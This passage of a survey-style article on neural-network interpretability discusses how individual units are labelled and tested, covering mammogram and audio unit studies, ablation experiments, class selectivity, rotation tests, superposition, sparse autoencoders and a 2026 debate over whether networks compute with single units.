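with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of images and $\rho$ is the share that contain the concept. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the limit for "dog" would be about 0.04 on Pascal and 0.14 on ADE20k, although ADE20k has nearly twice as many images. Rare concepts therefore need much larger probe datasets. Resampling can reveal this kind of uncertainty, but it can't reveal that Pascal would give a different label from ADE20k, because every resampled version contains photographs from the same collection.

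### Units that need specialist words

A probe dataset of everyday photographs is of little use for a network that reads medical scans. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) retrained four networks that had been trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and ResNet-152, to decide whether part of a mammogram showed cancer. They displayed the regions that activated each unit most, as in Network Dissection, but replaced its list of concepts with descriptions by two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all members of the research team.

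The experts labelled 134 units. Many of their descriptions matched categories in BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms, although the training labels recorded only whether cancer was present. One VGG-16 unit responded to "calcifications, innumerable", and an Inception-v3 unit responded to spiculated masses, which have spikes radiating from their edges. Another VGG-16 unit responded to the pectoral muscle, which has no category in BI-RADS. Some units had no clear connection with cancer, and others responded to several phenomena, such as both masses and calcifications.

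Specialists can therefore name units that would otherwise seem meaningless. But the study doesn't show how common such units are, because the researchers chose some of them for having mostly cancerous regions among their top examples. The experts also saw only regions that strongly activated the units, so their labels support claims about what each unit responds to most strongly but don't test how many instances of a labeled feature activate it.

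Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, automated the labelling by adapting CLIP-Dissect. They replaced CLIP with a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports, and worked with two radiologists to draw up 763 candidate labels, of which 369 related to mammography. A network trained on mammograms matched more of the mammography labels than one trained on ImageNet. However, the main comparison used a different labelling model for each network, so some of the difference may come from the labelling. The model used for the ImageNet network combined an image encoder trained on ImageNet with a text encoder trained on biomedical text, and had no further training on mammograms paired with reports.

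One study used a single labelling model to examine the effect of further training on particular tasks. It increased the matches for some concepts, such as benign calcifications, but the same training could reduce those for others, such as breast density. New training data can replace old matches as well as add new ones, as it did when the dog unit became a waterfall unit.

The example of an implant unit, unit 451, shows how much a small probe dataset can mislead. Four of the five images that activated it most showed breast implants, and four of its five best labels mentioned them. But half of the 84 probe images showed implants, so a unit with random activations would have at least four in its top five about 18 per cent of the time. In a layer of 451 or more units, that would be about 80 units. In a second example, which used a much larger probe dataset, all five of unit 242's top images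 showed multiple calcifications, and all five of its best labels contained the word.

### Photographs, drawings and written words

Even a very large collection of photographs can give too narrow a label if the unit also responds to other kinds of image. Goh, Olah and colleagues found such units in CLIP's image encoder (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). Unit 244 in one version responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to drawings of the character, and to images of the written word "spider". By contrast, a face unit in the older InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. The captions in CLIP's training data can use the same name for a photograph, a drawing and a logo, which probably makes such units more likely to form.

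Goh and colleagues examined 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They judged 76 per cent interpretable and another 18 per cent polysemantic, meaning that each responded to a mix of things that made sense separately. The spider unit differs from the cat-and-car unit in InceptionV1 because the things it responds to share a theme, even though they look nothing alike.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" found a unit for Donald Trump in every CLIP model it examined, and tested that label in one of them by sorting about 650 images by hand across a wide range of activations. More than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. At lower levels the unit also responded to close associates such as Mike Pence. "Trump" is therefore a good label for the unit's strongest activations, but something like "Trump and his political circle"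 covers more of the range.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that unit 1330 responds to piggy banks and also to the text "$$$", and that activating it can cause CLIP to classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank. A probe dataset without written text would support the label "piggy bank" but wouldn't reveal this mistake. The researchers also found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP can often recognise photographs taken there, so a missing label doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

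### Measuring how selective an audio unit is

Kawamura and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether matches in audio networks recur across datasets. They studied M2D, a transformer that learned without labels by predicting hidden parts of recordings. It has 36,864 units, in 12 layers of 3,072. For comparison, they trained a network with the same architecture on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds.

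They begin with the activation probability $P^{(c)}$, the share of clips in class $c$ for which a unit's activation is above zero. They divide each probability by the sum over all classes and calculate the entropy of the results:

$$\tilde P^{(c)} = \frac{P^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} P^{(c')}}, \qquad \mathrm{AAPE} = -\sum_c \tilde P^{(c)} \log \tilde P^{(c)}$$

AAPE stands for audio activation probability entropy. It is low when a unit is active mainly on a few classes. Here are three invented units and three classes:

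| Unit | Coughs | Dogs | Rain | AAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| C | 8% | 1% | 1% | 0.64 |

Unit A's probabilities add up to 1, so its entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.64. Unit B is equally active on all three classes, so its entropy is ln 3, the highest possible value. Unit C has the same entropy as unit A but misses 92 per cent of the coughs.

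If every class has the same number of clips, $\tilde P^{(c)}$ is the unit's precision for the class at a threshold of zero, and $P^{(c)}$ is its recall. Unit C shows that low entropy alone says little about recall, so the selection also takes activation probability into account:

1. Discard the 5 per cent of units that are least active.
2. Keep the units with the lowest entropy, 2 per cent for the two collections of everyday sounds and 1 per cent for the other datasets.
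3. Match a unit to a class if its activation probability for that class is in the top 5 per cent.

This method uses every clip, so it avoids the bias towards top-activating examples. But it counts a barely active unit the same as a strongly active one.

### What a fixed share of units can show

Kawamura and colleagues applied the procedure to eight datasets. The last two columns give the average number of matched units per class and, in brackets, the share of classes with at least one matched unit.

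| Dataset | Clips | Classes | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 2,000 | 50 everyday sounds | 37.9 (98%) | 24.7 (94%) |
| GISE-51 | 16,357 | 51 everyday sounds | 42.3 (100%) | 23.4 (80%) |
| VoxForge | 30,000 | 6 languages | 199.2 (100%) | 106.7 (100%) |
| VoxCeleb1 | 1,500 | speakers' gender and nationality | 28.7 (100%) | 8.4 (49%) |
| CREMA-D | 7,438 | acted emotions, or gender | 172.0 (100%) | 98.7 (100%) |
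| GTZAN | 1,000 | 10 musical genres | 70.2 (100%) | 48.1 (75%) |
| Surge | 44,000 | 9 octaves | 164.9 (100%) | 81.7 (100%) |
| NSynth | 22,000 | 11 instrument families, or 9 octaves | 98.5 (100%) | 49.7 (100%) |

They conclude that self-supervised training produces units for nearly every class, including classes not used in training, while supervised training limits the network to the categories it learned.

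The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the second step always keeps the 1 per cent of units with the lowest entropy, even if every unit in the network is active on nearly every clip. The procedure is therefore almost certain to find some "class-specific" units in any network, including an untrained one.

The selected units can also be less specific than their name suggests. Keeping 1 per cent of the network leaves about 350 units, but the self-supervised network averages 199 matching units for each of VoxForge's six languages, or about 1,195 matches in total. The average unit must therefore match at least three of the six languages. The procedure keeps the same number of units from both networks, so the self-supervised network could have higher counts because more of its units passed the third step, or because each unit matches more classes and is therefore less selective.

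The coverage figures are more informative, because a class isn't guaranteed a matching unit. The supervised network had no matching unit for about half the classes in VoxCeleb1. However, units that match several classes also raise coverage. Running the procedure on an untrained network and comparing the entropy values themselves would show how much of the result comes from training.

### Which matches recur in other recordings?

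To test whether a match carries over, Kawamura and colleagues calculated the IoU between the sets of units selected for classes in different datasets. This test is harder to pass by chance, because two random sets of 100 units from this network would share fewer than one unit on average.

In the self-supervised network, units selected for female speakers in VoxCeleb1 overlapped mainly with those selected for female speakers in CREMA-D, and the same was true for male speakers. The supervised network showed almost no such overlap. The self-supervised units may respond to pitch, which differs on average between men and women, rather than gender itself. Testing them on low-pitched female voices and high-pitched male voices would help separate the two.

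The octave matches held in both networks, even though NSynth and Surge produce their notes by different methods. The overlap was greatest for the lowest and highest octaves. But both collections consist of single synthesised notes, so the result doesn't show that the same units would follow pitch in a recording of a band.

Matches for everyday sounds held less well across datasets. ESC-50 and GISE-51 have many classes in common, but the units selected for a sound in one usually overlapped little with those selected for the same sound in the other. Units for flushing toilets and laughter overlapped more than most. Units for trains overlapped more with units for wind than with the other dataset's train units, and units for coughs overlapped more with units for dogs. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that train recordings often have wind in the background and that some coughs sound like barking.

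The pattern makes sense if the units respond to acoustic properties. An octave label covers a narrow range of pitches, while "train" can cover a whistle, a rattle or a distant rumble. A unit that responds to a steady rumble could match trains in one collection and wind in another. Its name would then depend on which recordings the researchers used, as with the labels from ADE20k and Pascal.

Units shared between classes in the same dataset also suggest that those classes have acoustic properties in common. Classical music and jazz shared more units than other pairs of genres, perhaps because vocals are less central to them than to pop. Anger and happiness, both high-energy emotions, shared more units than most other pairs of emotions.

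German overlapped with English, and Spanish, French, Italian and Russian overlapped with one another. Kawamura and colleagues relate this to the weakening of unstressed vowels, which is typical of Germanic languages and less common in Romance ones. Russian doesn't fit this explanation well, because it is Slavic and also weakens unstressed vowels. Differences in how people recorded the languages could also have contributed.

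### Switching off shared units

To test whether these units affect classification, Kawamura and colleagues set some of them to zero and measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the network's output. They compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units.

In the music test, Kawamura and colleagues removed the 26 units that classical and jazz share, less than 0.1 per cent of the network. They report that accuracy improved for country and pop, and they mention no loss for classical or jazz, which both started at 100 per cent. Accuracy for classical and jazz should have fallen if the classifier depended on these units to recognise them. Removing random units had no effect. They suggest that the classifier had relied too much on the shared units and had misclassified other genres as a result.

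The units therefore influence music classification, but the test doesn't show that they are necessary for recognising classical or jazz. Other units may carry the same information, or the classifier may have become less confident without making more mistakes.

The emotion test gives better evidence for the matches. Removing the 22 units that anger and happiness share lowered accuracy on those two emotions and caused only minor changes for the others. Removing random units caused smaller, scattered changes. A stricter comparison would remove units that are as active on angry and happy speech as those 22 but less selective, because a random set may contain many units that are rarely active on those clips.

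## Do networks compute with single units?

A label can describe a unit's activations accurately even if the network would give the same answers without that unit. To test whether the network uses the unit, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Wu et al. and Kawamura et al. did this with groups of units in sound networks. In image networks, researchers have also removed units one at a time, and their early results seemed to contradict each other.

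### Are selective units more important?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that strongly prefer one category matter more than units that don't. They measured this preference with class selectivity, which Gale and colleagues criticised under the name CCMAS. Class selectivity is 0 for a unit with the same average activation for every category and 1 for a unit that is active for only one.

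Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, went up. If the network relied mainly on selective units, removing them should have raised the loss most. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In one that sorts small photographs into ten categories, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than the others.

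Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the same small photographs. The five that classified new photographs best lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. They concluded that highly selective units may harm a network, and that studying such units, or generating images to excite them, may be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for whole categories, and cautioned that the result might not apply to units selective for features such as fur or wheels.

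### A small average can hide a large loss

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and measured accuracy on each category separately. Unit 115, in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

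The network has 365 categories with equal numbers of test photographs, so a loss of 23 points in one category lowers the average by only 23 / 365, or 0.06 points. Two invented units show how this affects a ranking:

| Unit | Effect of removing it | Loss in the worst category | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 points off two categories | 20 | 0.11 |
| Broad | 0.5 points off all 365 categories | 0.5 | 0.5 |

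On average, removing the broad unit does almost five times as much damage, but removing the narrow one nearly ruins performance on two categories, so both studies can be right. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same network. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a smaller loss overall but a larger loss in the category it affected most.

They also tested whether a unit's match with a concept helps predict what the network uses the unit for. They trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets with different random starting points. It used a unit's IoU with every Broden concept to predict which category's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. On units from two other AlexNets, the classifier picked the right category out of 365 for 39 per cent of them. This is good evidence that matches are connected to use, because the IoU scores come from activations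 alone. But the classifier had all of a unit's scores, so the result is weaker evidence that the single best label predicts use.

### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on scenes. For each category, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt accuracy on the training photographs, then tested the effect on other photographs. The table shows the results for ski resorts. The middle column is the balanced accuracy for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

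| Units kept | Ski resort or not | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other categories followed the same pattern. Removing a category's 20 most important units reduced average balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. The network therefore seems to use a small group of units for each category, with some units in several groups.

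The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units important for many categories also tended to match a concept better than units important for one or none. This suggests another reason class selectivity is a poor guide to importance. A snow unit may help identify ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so it is not especially selective for any one of them, even though "snow" describes it well.

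In the ski resort test, Bau and colleagues chose units by their effect and then looked up the labels. Their second experiment was a more direct test because they chose units by their labels. They used a network that generates pictures of churches from random numbers. Its units are active before the picture exists, so a "tree" unit cannot be detecting a tree and, if the label is right, must help to draw one.

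Researchers set the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for trees to zero. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The researchers then set 20 door units to high activations at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, especially in place of windows, in a size and style that suited the building, but almost never in the sky or on a tree.

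The labels therefore predicted what these groups of units would do, but they are incomplete descriptions. Removing 20 tree units left nearly half the tree area, so other units must also contribute to trees. Whether the door units produce a door depends on the activations around them.

### Can a network do without selective units?

Removing a unit shows how much a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing the quantity that training minimises:

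$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average class selectivity}$$

Training reduces selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative, because selectivity then adds to the loss, and increases it when $\alpha$ is positive. Twenty networks were trained for each setting.

A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, normally had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 per cent. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6 per cent, and even at 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. In a ResNet-20 trained on the ten-category photographs, reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at the highest strength the ResNet-18 fell to about 25 per cent.

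A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity. These sums were more selective than single units, as expected from a search for the maximum, but they also became less selective as the penalty grew. The networks had therefore not just moved their selectivity to combinations of units.

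These results are compatible with the damage that Zhou and colleagues found. An ordinary network can depend on its bed unit even if different training could have produced a network that doesn't. The results also don't show that networks can do without units for concepts, because the penalty applies only to preferences for categories. A fur unit that is equally active on a hundred kinds of animal has low class selectivity, so its penalty would be small.

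### Is a unit a special direction?

The list of activations in a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A weighted sum of units, such as 0.6 times one plus 0.8 times another, corresponds to a direction between the axes. The next layer computes such weighted sums, so it isn't obvious why the individual axes should mean anything.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that networks don't compute with single units. They compared the images that gave the highest values for single units with those for random directions, in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The two sets of images seemed equally coherent. For example, the top digits for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations rather than to individual units. However,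 they judged short rows of top images by eye, without scoring them.

In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues tested the same idea by rotating a layer's activations. Here is an invented layer with two units, one for dogs and one for trains, rotated by 45 degrees. If the original activations are $a$ and $b$, the new ones are $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$:

| Photograph | Dog unit | Train unit | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
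|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| train | 0 | 3 | −2.1 | 2.1 |

The rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers the original numbers. But new unit 2 responds equally to dogs and trains, so neither label fits it well.

Bau and colleagues did this with the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. They multiplied each list of activations $x$ by a random rotation matrix $Q$. If the rest of the network starts by multiplying by the transpose $Q^T$, which reverses the rotation, every output stays the same:

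$$g(Q^T Q x) = g(x)$$

Each new unit is a mixture of all 256 old ones, with weights of about 1/16 in size. As mentioned earlier, this mixing removed 80 per cent of the matched concepts, and smaller rotations removed fewer.

If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the rotation would have changed which concepts matched but not how many. The result therefore shows that looking at single units is better than looking at random combinations, though some carefully chosen combinations may be better still.

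The invented example suggests why Szegedy and colleagues reached a different conclusion. New unit 1 is highest for dogs, so its top images would all show dogs and look coherent, although its value also depends on trains. New unit 2 would look coherent too if the dogs in the collection happened to activate it slightly more than the trains. A mixture is easy to miss in a few top images and more likely to show up in an IoU calculated over a whole dataset.

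ReLU also provides a plausible reason for concepts to line up with a network's units. It replaces negative numbers with zero separately in each unit, so the choice of axes affects the calculation. If the invented layer applied ReLU after the rotation, the −2.1 would become 0, and rotating back would no longer recover the original activations.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether networks rely more on single units than on random directions, by removing each and measuring the loss in accuracy. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, the worst-hit category generally lost less accuracy after they removed a random direction than after they removed a unit. This also answers a possible objection to their main result, that with hundreds of categories, the worst-hit one would show a large loss by chance whatever they removed.

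### Three concepts in two units

A common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, describe it as the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions, by giving each feature a combination of units. Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent coughs, rain and church bells:

| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cough: $u_1 - u_2$ | Rain: $u_2 - u_1$ | Bells: $u_1 + u_2 - 1$ |
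|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| church bells | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cough in the rain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last three columns show what a later layer can calculate from the two units, with negative results replaced by zero. That layer can identify each sound correctly when the sound occurs alone. Unit 1 responds to both coughs and bells, and unit 2 to both rain and bells, so anyone labelling the units would call both polysemantic. In the last row, a cough in the rain gives the same activations as bells, so the later layer cannot tell them apart. If coughs and rain rarely occur together, this mistake has little effect on the network's performance.

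A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three concepts. It turns the activations $x$ into a longer list of features $f$, and then uses the features to reconstruct the activations as $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a rule that keeps most features at zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. In the example, a perfect solution would use the formulas in the last three columns as its features. It would reconstruct the activations by adding (1, 0) for a cough, (0, 1) for rain and (1, 1) for bells, each multiplied by its feature's value.

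In the same example, the autoencoder activates only the bells feature for a cough in the rain. Its reconstruction is perfect, so the training signal gives no sign of the mistake. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the features are the ones the network uses, and their labels need the same tests as labels for units.

### Sparse autoencoders for sound and images

Aparin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of two speech networks, Whisper and HuBERT, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and everyday sounds. HuBERT learned by predicting hidden parts of recordings. Each autoencoder has eight times as many features as its layer has dimensions, and about 50 of these features are active at any moment.

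To test whether the features depend on chance, Aparin and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points. They treated two features as the same if the sets of inputs that activate them had a high enough IoU. They report that over half the features recurred, but their counts for HuBERT suggest that this is true only of the later layers. Of the 6,144 features in each autoencoder (eight for each of the layer's 768 dimensions), 419 recurred in layer 1, 1,768 in layer 4, 2,930 in layer 7, 4,295 in layer 10 and 3,164 in layer 12. The share rises from about 7 per cent to 70 per cent and then falls to 51 per cent. The true shares may be higher if some features were never active on the speech recordings used for this comparison.

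Features from HuBERT did not match those from Whisper. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and tasks. An autoencoder can therefore produce fairly repeatable sound features for one layer of one network, but other networks may not share them.

They also tested how concentrated each concept is by removing features, starting with the most informative, until a classifier could no longer detect the concept. This required removing 19 to 27 per cent of the features, which they present as evidence that the autoencoder separates concepts well. But that is roughly 1,200 to 1,700 of the 6,144 features, so dividing a layer into more features doesn't guarantee one feature per concept. A few features may be enough to detect laughter, for example, while hundreds of others still carry some information about it.

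Features can still be useful for changing what a network does. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues found the features that best predicted this mistake and shifted them in the opposite direction, which reduced the false detections by 70 per cent with almost no increase in transcription errors. This shows that these features affect the output, but not that each one has a clear meaning.

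Researchers use sparse autoencoders in similar ways for images. Cywiński and Deja (2025), cited by Aparin and colleagues, used them to remove chosen concepts from an image generator without retraining it. *SALVE* and the study by Bouanani and colleagues, both discussed earlier, visualised or labelled the features of autoencoders trained on image networks.

Some properties may not fit a single feature either. Notes an octave apart sound alike, so pitch can be drawn as a helix that rises by one turn per octave. If $p$ is the number of semitones above a low C, its position on the helix is

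$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi p}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi p}{12},\; \frac{p}{12}\right)$$

Suppose a music network stored pitch this way and one unit held the first number. The unit's value would be 1 for every C, 0.87 for B and C sharp, 0 for E flat and A, and −1 for F sharp. Its top examples would all be Cs, so it would look like a C detector, even though it holds one of three numbers that together specify any pitch. Lin and Xia found rings of 12 chord features, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

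### The case for returning to single units

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* and *Curve detectors*, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up on single units too early. Cammarata now thinks researchers misread the main examples of superposition in image networks. One was a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog units, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata re-examined this circuit and found no later unit that recovers the car feature from the combination of dog units.

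The cat-and-car unit is another example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now attributes the unit's response to a V shape that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues had looked for a shared feature and found none. Testing the unit on drawings of a plain V, and on photographs of cats and cars with the V covered, would help decide between the two explanations.

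Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After retraining at the same size and on the same data, but with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. In smaller versions, a unit covered a broader concept, such as many kinds of car, instead of a mixture of unrelated things.

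If this holds up, many polysemantic units result from poor architecture rather than something networks need. This fits the earlier evidence that training details such as batch normalisation can greatly change the number of matches. But judging what a unit responds to as "easily interpretable" is a different standard from finding a label that correlates highly with the unit's whole range of activations. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the best short labels for late units had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the units' activations. Applying the same test to the modified InceptionV1 would show how much of the difference between the two results is due to the network and how much to the standard.

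Cammarata also studied language models, treating a unit's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these poles had one main function, and about 7 per cent had two related functions. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one function.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each unit contributes to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the unit makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

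They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A unit could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. They also found that each fact was spread over many units, though most of those units represented something related to it.

A network made of understandable units can still be hard to understand if it uses very many of them at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that units in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell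 from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

Other critics doubt the broader claim. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

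Cammarata's evidence includes image networks, while Shone and Dunlap studied only language models. Neither work covers audio networks, so neither shows whether those compute with single units. The evidence against single units is also incomplete. Aparin and colleagues assume that units are polysemantic and support this with work on other kinds of network. Faisal and colleagues collected ratings that favoured autoencoder features, but they chose the features and variables in a way that made the comparison uneven. A fairer test would pick feed-forward units and autoencoder features at random from the same layer and check their labels against every recording. Researchers could also use Shone and Dunlap's approach. If a unit responds to both coughs and barking, for example, they could set it to zero and see whether the network gets worse at naming both sounds, only one, or neither.
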